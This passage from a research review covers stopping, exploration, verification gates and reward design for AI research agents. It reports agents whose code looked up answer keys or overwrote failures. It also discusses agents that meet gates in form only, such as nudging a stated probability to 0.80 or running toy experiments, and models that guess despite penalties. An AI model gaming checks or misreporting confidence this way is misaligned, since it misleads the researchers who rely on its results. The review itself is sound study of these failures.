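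None of these cases clearly shows an agent replacing a good answer with a worse one after running more experiments. Reruns like those in Epoch AI's test can make a report more misleading, but more often the extra experiments seem to have wasted resources that better experiments could have used.

### How one agent can make both errors

An agent that can't think of a good next experiment has to either stop and risk concluding prematurely, or run a poor one and risk overexploring. Which it does depends on its habits and on whether the harness lets it finish.

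GPT-5.5 seems to have made both mistakes on *DiscoverPhysics*. Its predictions kept improving with more rounds, but its explanations and pass rate hardly improved beyond four. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on one kind of law early and then refined the details. If so, it stopped considering alternatives too soon and spent too long on the law it had chosen. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving on all three measures up to 16 rounds, so the problem seems to vary between models.

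*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which agents chose 50 times between two partners of unequal ability. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. On *InnovatorBench* (2025), an agent knew it had roughly 21 hours left but cancelled a training run that needed about 10 hours so that it could look for a more efficient method, and its final result suffered.

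A better stopping rule would not fix this. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried about four different candidates in its 60 measurements on GB1. A perfect rule could have ended those campaigns early and saved most of the measurements, but the final pick would still have been worth only about 1.1 out of 8.76. With the list of untried candidates, the pick's value rose above 4. Forcing an agent to continue has the same limitation. In the second detector run by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent used its whole budget and still tested its ideas too weakly.

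Telling the agent to explore more may not be enough either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models that said they intended to explore chose less familiar options, but the strength of that intention did not predict how much information they gained.

### Compared with the evidence for early stopping

The evidence that agents choose poor experiments is better controlled than the evidence that they stop too early. Wellocate and *SlowLab* have known true values, and their researchers registered the main comparisons in advance and ran dozens of campaigns per model. Much of the evidence for early stopping comes from a few long runs judged by experts, or from larger sets of runs judged by an AI model. The early-stopping studies are closer to real research, though, and several used the strongest models of their time. The greenhouse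 study used only cheap models, and two of the three models that re-tested heavily in Wellocate date from 2025.

There is less evidence that research agents experiment for too long. Wellocate's agents had 60 measurements to use and no reason to save any, so the study couldn't measure whether they would have stopped at the right time. The clearest cases, such as the agents that kept searching after judging every result useless, come from simpler tasks. The design of a test may also determine which error appears. An agent that decides when to submit has many chances to stop too early, while one given a fixed number of experiments can only make the error of wasting them. To compare the two errors fairly, researchers would need to let the same agent stop at any point and reward it for unspent budget.

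## Stopping rules enforced from outside the model

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, small models that ignored their own judgments of useless results did better when the harness acted on those judgments after five failures in a row. Research needs more than a failure count, because the harness must also decide whether a success is convincing and whether a report that looks finished should end the run.

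*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* gives two reasons for not letting the agent decide when to stop. An agent that has spent hours raising a score will judge its final candidate by the same score, so whatever misled the search will probably mislead the review too. And a prompt has no effect once the agent has stopped, whereas an external harness can restart it. A harness can also add up evidence without arithmetic mistakes and keep unfavorable results that an agent might leave out, but the totals are of no use if the experiments were badly designed.

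### How POPPER decides

The most rigorous of these systems is POPPER, which Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built to test hypotheses such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a molecule that immune cells use as a signal. Nobody can test a sentence like that directly, so language models break it into smaller claims that data can address. One round works like this:

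1. A design agent proposes a sub-hypothesis and its null version, for example that ZAP70's activity has no correlation with that of related genes. The agent sees earlier tests and their p-values, but only the names and descriptions of the data tables, not their contents.
2. A relevance checker, also a language model, scores how strongly the main null hypothesis implies this smaller null. If the score is too low, the design agent must propose something else.
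3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
4. The harness converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into a running product.
5. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated rate of false findings, the harness stops and declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a maximum number of tests.

The system is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories. But the system tries to refute the null hypothesis instead, as an ordinary significance test does.

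The conversion in step 4 is

*e* = κ*p*^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

The published example fits κ = 1/2, which makes the e-value 1/(2√*p*). If the null is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the e-value averages exactly 1. Each test is then a fair bet against the null. The design agent can choose its next bet based on all earlier results, because switching between fair games gives a gambler no advantage. With α at 10%, the chance that the product of the e-values ever reaches 10 for a false hypothesis is therefore at most 10%.

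Huang and colleagues give the p-values and running product for the ZAP70 hypothesis. The separate e-values follow from the formula:

| Round | What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical interactions with related proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Correlated activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Shared effects of genetic variants | test failed | 0.5 | 1.3 |
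| 4 | Rare variants linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The product passes 10 in round 4, so the harness stops there. The published total of 30.78 is correct only if the failed third test counts as a p-value of 1, which halves the product. This penalty is sensible because an agent could otherwise look at a disappointing analysis, report that it had crashed, and move on with the product unchanged.

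The formula works for any kind of test, but it discards some evidence. Validating a hypothesis at the 10% level takes one test with a p-value of 0.0025, two at 0.025 each, or five at about 0.10 each. In the running example, 25 pairs averaging 1 point have a one-sided p-value of 0.006, which converts to an e-value of 6.3. The likelihood ratio for the same data is 22.8. An agent that knows what effect size to expect should use the likelihood ratio, but POPPER's agents choose their own tests and often don't know this.

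### Error rates

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, which supplied 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on a set of genes that might regulate interleukin-2. They made false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data, which breaks any real relationship between the columns. They tolerated an error rate of 10%, and the harness allowed three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on the gene task.

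| Version | False findings, DiscoveryBench | False findings, genes | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 8.2% | 64% | 58% |
| o1 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 65% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84% | 84% |
| Sonnet, no relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61% | 90% |
| Sonnet, p-values combined by Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74% | 80% |

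With a capable model, POPPER's error rate stayed close to the limit. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, produced two to three times as many false findings as it should have. It requires independent tests and doesn't account for stopping early. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who tried the gene task had error rates and power similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long. The group was too small to rule out a large difference in accuracy.

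In the Haiku row, the harness validated 78% of the false gene hypotheses, even though it applied the same formula and threshold. A rule may not make up for a weak model, because the proof limits errors only if the numbers the agent supplies satisfy the proof's assumptions.

POPPER also has no way to conclude that a hypothesis is false. When it reaches the maximum number of tests, it returns "unvalidated". If half of all hypotheses are true, then at the rates for Sonnet on DiscoveryBench, 86% of the validated ones and 29% of the unvalidated ones are true. A research agent that treated "unvalidated" as "refuted" would drop many true hypotheses, so it should report the result as inconclusive.

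### Assumptions a language model can break

The proof requires that if the main hypothesis is false, every sub-hypothesis is false too. An irrelevant test violates this condition. ZAP70 might be unusually active in immune cells for reasons unrelated to interleukin-2, and a tiny p-value for that fact would push the product over the threshold. Removing the relevance checker raised false findings on the gene task from 8% to 34%. The checker is more lenient than human raters, rating 85% of a sample of proposals as strongly implied, while the humans passed 77%.

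The test must also be fair given everything the agent knew when choosing it. Hiding the data from the design agent helps, but the execution agent still inspects and cleans the table before picking a statistical test that suits the distribution. If it tries two methods and returns the lower p-value, the test is no longer fair, and the harness can't detect this from the single number it receives. Committing to the whole analysis in code before opening the table would prevent this, though the agent would then have more trouble with messy data.

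Training data may create a similar problem. The proof assumes that the agents' training is independent of the data they test, but POPPER draws on public biological databases that scientists have written about for years. A model may have learned in training that a gene and a trait are associated in one of these databases, and then propose a test of that association. Shuffled data can't reveal this problem, because shuffling destroys the association the model learned. Error rates on real data might therefore be higher than those in the table.

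Mistakes in individual steps also caused many of POPPER's failures. Huang and colleagues attributed 36% of the failures to misread p-values, 28% to ineffective experiments, and 17% to sub-hypotheses that did not follow from the main one.

### Refusing a weak stop

The control loop in *Search Discipline* is meant for the many research questions that don't yield a clean p-value, and it uses a language model where POPPER uses a formula. A monitoring program launches the research agent and controls its terminal. It waits until a job has finished and the result files have stopped changing, then sends a summary of the evidence to a separate language model, the judge, which decides whether the agent has met the terms of the task. The monitor then does nothing, sends a correction, or reopens the run. Even after the agent writes its final report, the run isn't finished until the monitor records it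 as finished.

The task was to improve how an ecosystem model predicts the area burned by wildfires. The agent produced two serious candidates with global scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference well within the noise. But the higher-scoring one cut the accuracy for boreal forest by 0.086, while the other cut it by only 0.004. This loss didn't show in the global average because better predictions in regions with few fires offset it. The judge rejected the higher-scoring candidate and accepted the other.

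In another run, the loop rejected a result that looked finished and sent the agent back to try combinations it had skipped. The agent found nothing better, and the loop certified the original model as the answer. Forcing an agent to search longer is safe only if it is allowed to finish without an improvement, because an agent that has to keep testing useless changes will eventually find one that looks significant.

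The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of one certified run and a few others in which the loop intervened, with no count of how often the loop was right. The judge was also the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5. It wasn't judging its own candidate, which probably helps, but it could easily make the same mistakes about wildfires as the agent.

### Putting beliefs on record

Another approach is to make the agent record how each result changes its confidence in a hypothesis. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) does this with its Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. A permanent registry lists each hypothesis with the agent's stated probability that it is true. The agent can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and a reason. The registry accepts the verdict "supported" at a probability of 0.8 or more and "refuted" at 0.2 or less. A hypothesis that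 the agent can't take further becomes "dormant", again with a stated reason.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave agents three questions about which crystal structures are favored in a simulated physical model, and why. In one run, the agent assigned a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, lowered it to 0.14 after testing, proposed a revised version at 0.58, and then lowered that to 0.18. A human reader can follow each step, which is rarely possible in an ordinary log.

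An agent with an ordinary planning prompt and the same tools, except the protocol's tool for recording belief updates, spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The missing tool partly explains the difference. The comparison shows that the protocol produces records, but it doesn't show that the protocol produces better conclusions, because the study did not score conclusions against known answers.

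The protocol also can't make an agent record everything. One run with GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open on average, while GPT-5.5 settled all of its own.

The gates at 0.8 and 0.2 are also rather loose. In the running example, an agent that starts at 50% and updates correctly would cross one of them after about 7 pairs and would be wrong about 20% of the time. If it counted every pair twice, it would be wrong about a third of the time while recording 80% confidence. Overshoot makes both error rates somewhat lower. The registry checks only the number the agent enters, so its verdicts are no better calibrated than the agent's probabilities.

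### Undoing a commitment

An early conclusion does more harm when later work depends on it, as in the runs where Shi and colleagues found agents building on false improvements. In *DEEPREWIND*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tried to both prevent and repair such conclusions in agents that research a question on the web and write a report.

Their system, DeepRewind, keeps a graph of the agent's sources, claims, hypotheses, plans and draft passages, with links showing which depend on which. Before the agent accepts a claim, a language model predicts what else would change. The system then calculates

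risk = (κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − *T*).

Here κ (unrelated to POPPER's κ) is how sharply the commitment would narrow the competing hypotheses, λ is the share of the evidence that contradicts the claim, and γ is the effort needed to redo whatever would come to depend on it. *T* is the estimated chance that later research would expose an error. All four run from 0 to 1, and the system blocks the commitment if the risk exceeds 0.35 or if the evidence is closely divided.

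Suppose two explanations are equally likely, and accepting a claim would raise one of them to 90%. Then κ is 0.53. If a quarter of the evidence conflicts with the claim, λ is 0.25, and if four later steps would depend on the claim, γ is 0.6 at the published settings. If *T* is 0.5, the risk is 0.23 and the agent may commit. If *T* is 0.1, the risk is 0.41 and the system blocks the claim. The decision can therefore depend on *T*, a language model's guess about whether a mistake would be discovered, and Abaskohi and colleagues did not check how accurate those guesses were.

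After the system commits to a claim, a monitor checks for reliable contrary evidence. If belief in the claim falls below 50%, the system withdraws it, marks dependent plans and passages as out of date, and keeps findings with independent support.

With GPT-4o as the research agent, 31.7% of accepted commitments were later contradicted without DeepRewind, compared with 13.1% with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from blocking. The gate alone lowered the rate to 14.5%, while rollback alone lowered it only to 31.2%, partly because a commitment still counts as premature after the system has repaired it. Rollback alone did raise the share of expected findings in the report from 16.2% to 17.8% on one benchmark, compared with 19.6% for the full system.

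The measure counts a commitment as premature only if the agent later finds evidence against it, so an agent that commits and stops looking gets a perfect score. The gate has a related weakness. It always passes a claim that nothing yet contradicts and nothing depends on, however little evidence supports it, because λ and γ are then both zero and the risk can't exceed 1/3. An agent that saw +1.5 points on its first pair of training runs could be making such a claim.

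A research harness could still use the rollback. If an agent adopts a lucky result as its new baseline and a rerun fails to reproduce it, a dependency graph would show which later changes the agent had rejected because they fell short of that baseline. The agent could then retest those changes, although the computing time already spent on them would be lost.

### Other signals for stopping

Some harnesses monitor a run for signs that it is failing. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts from a verifier, a model that scores each step of a run for the chance of success. It learns from past runs how much more likely a sequence of scores is in failed runs than in successful ones, and it ends the run if this ratio passes a threshold. It sets the threshold using the highest ratio that each successful past run reached, so checking after every step doesn't add false alarms,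 although it would with the forecasts that Lin and colleagues studied. On a set of mathematics problems, the agent used 16% fewer tokens but lost 14% of its original accuracy.

The guarantee covers only the rate at which the system stops runs that would have succeeded, and only for runs like those in the past data. To hold that rate to 5% with the published settings, the system needs at least 116 successful runs just to set the threshold. A team testing ideas about model training is unlikely to have that many comparable successes. Such a monitor would also tend to stop an unusual project that looks hopeless until its last day.

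Semantic early stopping ends a run when successive drafts barely differ in meaning, which the harness measures by converting each draft into a list of numbers. This can save work when a writer and a critic keep exchanging nearly identical versions. But an agent that keeps refitting one bad idea will produce drafts as stable as those of an agent that has found the right answer. In the running example, an agent whose average stays at 0.5 would write the same uncertain summary after each pair, even though more pairs could settle the question.

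*SelfAI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model judges whether recent experiments have brought diminishing returns and whether the unexplored options look worth trying. Wu and colleagues tested it on 12 tasks, mostly searches for good model settings among results they had already recorded. They report that it found good settings with fewer wasted trials than other methods, but that it sometimes stopped before finding the best setting and sometimes searched for too long. A run of poor results can look like diminishing returns when the best settings are in a region the system hasn't searched.

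Their scoring formula also rewards stopping early. It multiplies the gain by one minus the average of two shares: the share of available trials used when the search found its best result, and the share used when it stopped. A search that achieves 90% of the possible gain after 10% of the trials and stops after 20% scores 0.77. One that finds the best possible setting after 50% and stops after 60% scores 0.45. This formula may suit a tuning job that uses little compute, but it would be a poor way to judge a search for a drug.

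*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) extends the Station, a simulated research community, for open-ended work. Six agents choose their own projects over 300 rounds, and a schedule limits when they can stop one. Each agent must submit a proposal to a Supervisor agent and stay with the project for a fixed period, and the Supervisor rarely lets anyone leave early. Every 50 rounds, agents must also pause and reassess whether their work is worth pursuing. On a task built from a published paper, the agents recovered 75.8% of the paper's findings with these two mechanisms and 57.9% without them, averaged over three runs each. The average project also lasted longer with the mechanisms, at 67.0 rounds compared with 55.5.

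A fixed commitment counters the habit of dropping ideas after one weak test, but it keeps agents working on bad ideas as well as good ones. One of the paper's original researchers rated the 24 proposals that went beyond its findings and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5. The Station also occasionally reminds agents not to overstate their findings. Du and Chung's comparison removed the Supervisor and the reassessments but kept the reminders, so it doesn't show whether the reminders work.

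### Reviewers that rerun the code

A harness can also withhold a conclusion until a reviewer approves it. The largest trial of this idea so far is reported in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies, posted their code and data, and reviewed each other's work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for about $53.

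Reviewers that read only the text were nearly useless for deciding whether a draft should pass. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these openly described the limitation. In the agent editor's words, such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". At these rates, if half of all drafts are faulty, an objection raises the probability that a draft is faulty from 50% to only 52%. The sample is small, but Maier also reports that all 21 text-only judges failed a basic check with scrambled text.

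Reading the code worked much better. When the text reviewers went offline for lack of credit, the editor examined the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own study, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without those answers, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

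A guest editor also tested which criticisms mattered by turning 276 of them into scripts and running these on the authors' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. About half of the major criticisms, which a cautious author might have answered with a caveat, did not overturn the main conclusion.

A rerun can confirm a number without confirming what the agent concluded from it. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. If an experiment compares only three pairs of training runs and finds nothing significant, rerunning its code will reproduce that result perfectly, but a test that small misses most real improvements. The reviewer must also calculate what size of effect the experiment could have detected to catch this mistake. Many of the agents ran on the same families of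 models, so a reviewer may well make the same error as the author.

### Meeting a gate in form only

An agent might learn to produce whatever a gate requires without doing the work behind it. None of these systems was used with an agent that was trying to pass with as little work as possible, so the size of the problem is unknown. But agents with no apparent intention to cheat have already done something close to it. For example, the gate that Kirgis and colleagues added did not keep their agents exploring.

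The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol is open to the same failure, because the agent assigns the probability of its own hypothesis and certifies that its own evidence is sound. An agent at 0.78 can finish by entering 0.80. In the published runs, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. The agent may have reserved high probabilities for good ideas, but Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that it may also have failed to test the hypotheses it favoured hard enough. They suggest replacing the agent's certificate with automatic checks or an independent auditor.

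Gates that require a minimum amount of work are easy to satisfy. If the harness blocks any conclusion before 16 pairs of runs, an agent can do all 16 on a toy dataset where most of a real improvement doesn't show up. It meets the requirement but learns little about the data its user cares about.

A gate is harder to pass without doing the required work if it depends on something the agent doesn't write. A harness can take each result directly from the training job, include every pair the agent ordered, and calculate the e-value itself. It can also reserve fresh data that the agent never sees until it has fixed its analysis. All of this is practical today for comparing two training recipes. It's much harder for questions such as why a model behaves as it does, where somebody must still judge whether the experiment was relevant. For those questions, the harness needs a reviewer, preferably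 one that runs the code and uses a different model from the agent's.

A gate should also let an agent stop with an inconclusive verdict, provided the agent lists the experiments it ran and names the one that would settle the question. An agent could misuse this option to stop too early, too, so the harness should first check whether that experiment fits within the remaining budget.

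## Training an agent to know when it knows enough

A harness can block a weak conclusion, but the agent will keep proposing them unless its training discourages it. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the most reward. What the model learns about stopping therefore depends largely on how much reward it gets for a wrong answer compared with admitting that the question is still open.

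### When concluding pays

Suppose a right conclusion earns 1, an inconclusive verdict earns 0 and a wrong conclusion earns −*L*. If the agent's conclusion has probability *p* of being right, concluding earns it

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

on average. This is more than 0 only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong conclusion (*L*) | Confidence above which concluding pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | any |
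| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 19 | 95% |

In the running example, the agent whose 16 pairs average 0.85 points is 80% sure. On average, it gains nothing by concluding at *L* = 4 and loses 3 points at *L* = 19. At *L* = 0, every agent should announce a conclusion, even one that is only 50% sure.

Marking answers only as right or wrong amounts to setting *L* to 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this rewards guessing and proposes that test instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers.

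Stating the penalty may not stop a model that has already learned to guess from guessing. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could decline to answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model that is right 90% of the time loses an average of 9.1 points per question, while it would lose nothing by declining. Newer models may respond better.

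### Paying for experiments too

A penalty for wrong conclusions gives the agent a reason to experiment only if the results might raise its confidence past the threshold. Suppose some experiments will move its confidence from 50% to either 80% or 20%. At *L* = 4, the agent gains nothing by running them, because concluding at 80% confidence earns 0 on average, the same as giving up at the start.

A squared-error reward, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, gives credit for partial progress. The agent states a confidence *q*, and its penalty is (*q* − 1)² if the claim is true and *q*² if it is false. The agent does best by stating its real probability *p*, and its average penalty is then *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 at 50% and 0.16 at either 80% or 20%, so experiments that move the agent from 50% to either value reduce its average penalty by 0.09. The agent should run them if the total penalty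 for running them is smaller than that. In the running example they would take about 7 pairs on average, so a pair is worth running if the penalty for running it is less than about 0.013.

A single pair lowers the expected penalty by about 0.015 at 50% confidence and 0.002 at 90%. Under the earlier payoffs of ±100, a pair at 90% was worth almost nothing. A squared-error reward is therefore less likely to teach an agent to quit just because no single run could change its conclusion. But like Lindley's measure of information, it rewards precision that nobody needs.

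The two kinds of reward are closely related. Imagine a reader who acts on a claim only if the agent's confidence is at least *t*, and who then gains 1 − *t* if the claim is true and loses *t* if it is false. Write *y* = 1 for a true claim and *y* = 0 for a false one. Adding up the results for readers with every *t* from 0 to 1 gives *qy* − *q*²/2, and doubling this gives

2*qy* − *q*² = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

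which is a reward for being right minus the squared error. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its training reward this way. It suits a research agent that doesn't know whether its reader needs 60% confidence or 95%.

### What rewards for right answers teach

Most search agents are trained with rewards only for correct answers. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested how this affects how often a model declines to answer when it can't find the answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1, a common method for teaching models to search, and gave it questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of them. Within 100 training steps, that fell to between 3% and 14%.

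Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, reached what looks like the opposite result. Their benchmark, SeekBench, labels the evidence an agent has at each turn as good if it is both clear and sufficient to answer the question. They compared four trained search agents with the model the agents started from, using 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions:

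| | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but gave no answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Four trained agents together | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |
| Search-R1 alone | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

Training made premature answers much less common but barely changed the calibration error, which measures how far an agent is from answering when, and only when, its evidence is good. The trained agents' premature answers, those given without supporting evidence, were right 8.4% of the time, compared with 31.6% for answers given with good evidence.

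The incentives can explain both results. At *L* = 0, raising confidence from 50% to 80% raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8, so an agent has good reason to keep searching when there is something to find, but it never has a reason to report that it found nothing. SeekBench mostly measures searching, while the deleted evidence in *EchoSpec* tests whether an agent admits that it found nothing. A research agent needs to do both, because some experiments can't settle the question they were meant to answer.

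The trained agents also still answered partly on a schedule. Shao and colleagues found that agents answered at about the same point whether or not they had reached good evidence. They judged the answer premature in 76.5% of runs, using a measure that isn't comparable with the 35.3% in the table. Training didn't improve the reasoning either. The untrained model with examples in its prompt supported 27% of its reasoning steps with retrieved evidence, more than any trained agent, and Search-R1 supported 8%. An AI model labelled most of these runs, though its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

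*KARL* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of searches its agent made after finding everything it needed, but some runs became shorter because the agent committed to an answer on partial evidence.

Agents may have more trouble stopping than judging evidence. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, models kept using a broken search tool when the alternative was to answer. The same models switched after the first useless result when the alternative was a slower backup tool.

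### Training with a penalty for mistakes

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model directly on a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −*L* for a wrong answer, using a separate copy for each value of *L*. The tasks were logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The copy trained with no penalty answered every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. The copy trained at *L* = 1 got fewer than 2% wrong. It declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned to tell them apart.

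On harder mathematics problems, a larger model showed the same trade-off:

| Penalty | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0 | 11.4% | almost none | 88.6% |
| *L* = 10 | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A team would have to choose the penalty before training, because a model trained for one penalty can do badly under another. The puzzle model trained at *L* = 0 scored 0.84 when mistakes carried no penalty, but −2.36 when the penalty was 20. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model that was given the penalty in its prompt. The rate at which it declined to answer changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for the models trained separately for each penalty.

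*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar failure in another team's method to the way the training procedure normalizes rewards. The procedure samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 19. The size of the penalty matters only if the group contains right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare.

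RLEC leaves out the division. It also shrinks the rewards for high targets as training goes on, because a 99% target needs a penalty of 99 for a mistake, and a few such mistakes could dominate the training. Multiplying all three rewards by the same number doesn't move the threshold. If the agent also received a penalty for each experiment, the trainer would have to shrink that penalty too, or it would discourage experiments too strongly at high targets.

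With RLEC, one model could follow different confidence targets. As the requested confidence rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from declining about 19% of questions to declining about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. On a benchmark of obscure facts, its accuracy fell below its targets by an average of 38 percentage points. A research team that asked such a model for 95% confidence would still have to check how often it was right.

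### Training stated confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used a method called RLCR to train models to give an answer and a confidence. The reward is *y* − (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states *p* as its confidence, and that reward is *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

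If the reward were only the negative squared error of the stated confidence, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn a perfect 0, while an honest answer with 50% confidence would earn −0.25. Adding a reward for being right fixes this for squared error but not for the logarithmic score, another standard measure of calibration. With the logarithmic score, the honest 50% answer earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is still worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

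Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from which they had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer. The model therefore had to notice when its evidence was incomplete. The calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, six other benchmarks |
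|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% | 0.40 |
| Trained on right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% | 0.46 |
| Trained with RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% | 0.21 |

Training with RLCR nearly eliminated overconfidence on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward.

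On the other benchmarks, an error of 0.21 is a large improvement over 0.46, but confidence is still off by about 21 percentage points. RLCR models also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A research agent with that fault might be 80% sure in one run that a change works and 80% sure in the next that it doesn't.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

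These methods train an agent to judge an answer it already has. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, instead trained the decision to stop gathering information. In their main test, an agent reads a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient and decides after each question whether the doctor knows enough for a diagnosis. The method has five steps:

1. Measure what each question contributed. After every exchange, a separate model attempts the diagnosis 50 times from the conversation so far, and the researchers record how often it is right.
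2. Find the decisive exchange, where one question and its answer raise the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. The conversation up to and including that exchange becomes an example of when to stop.
3. Make a near-copy. GPT-4o replaces the last question with a different one, and repeats this until the success rate is below 30%. The new conversation is equally long and almost identical but lacks the decisive fact, so it becomes an example of when to continue.
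4. Have GPT-4o write a reason for each decision, such as which symptom is still missing.
5. Fine-tune the agent on these examples, so that it learns to write a reason and then decide.

In one version, the researchers then added reinforcement learning. The agent earned +1 for stopping when the success rate was at least 50% or continuing when it was lower, and −1 otherwise. The 50% threshold is the same as for *L* = 1. This scheme also rewards continuing below 50% even if no further question could help, so the agent never learns to give up.

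Liu and colleagues compared each agent with a simple rule that stopped after the same average number of questions. An agent can beat that rule only by choosing better moments to stop. CaRT clearly beat it, while the untrained model and a model fine-tuned on ordinary examples did about as well as the rule. Reinforcement learning also gave strong results but tended to make the conversations longer.

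For mathematics, the agent decided when another model had reasoned long enough. CaRT solved more problems from a 2025 competition, with less reasoning, than the untrained model or ordinary fine-tuning. On these problems, reinforcement learning made the reasoning slightly longer without improving the results.

Removing parts of the method showed that the matched pairs contributed most and the written reasons helped less. The model fine-tuned on ordinary examples had learned to stop more often as a conversation grew longer, regardless of its content. The models trained on pairs became much more likely to stop just after the decisive fact appeared.

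The evidence for the written reasons is mixed. Liu and colleagues gave three models 102 new conversations, half with the decisive fact and half without, and checked their decisions. They also trained a simple classifier to read the right decision from each model's internal state:

| | Right decision | Right decision, read from internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 57% | 58% |
| Trained on pairs, no reasons | 85% | 65% |
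| Trained on pairs with reasons | 66% | 77% |

They take the last column as a sign that reasons help a model learn something more general. But that column comes from about 30 test conversations, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The agent's actual decisions were much worse with reasons than without.

For a research agent, a matched pair might be two logs of 16 training runs each that differ only in the last few runs, which test the change on the user's own data in one log and repeat a toy experiment in the other. *EchoSpec* applies a similar idea to search by training on altered versions of the same collection of documents. Some versions contain extra copies of a claim, which should not change the answer, while others have evidence rewritten or deleted, which should. The reason for such training is that repetition can end a search early. When one page repeated a claim, agents reached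 the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of runs, but with eight such pages they reached it in only 20% to 31%.

### A small judge trained separately

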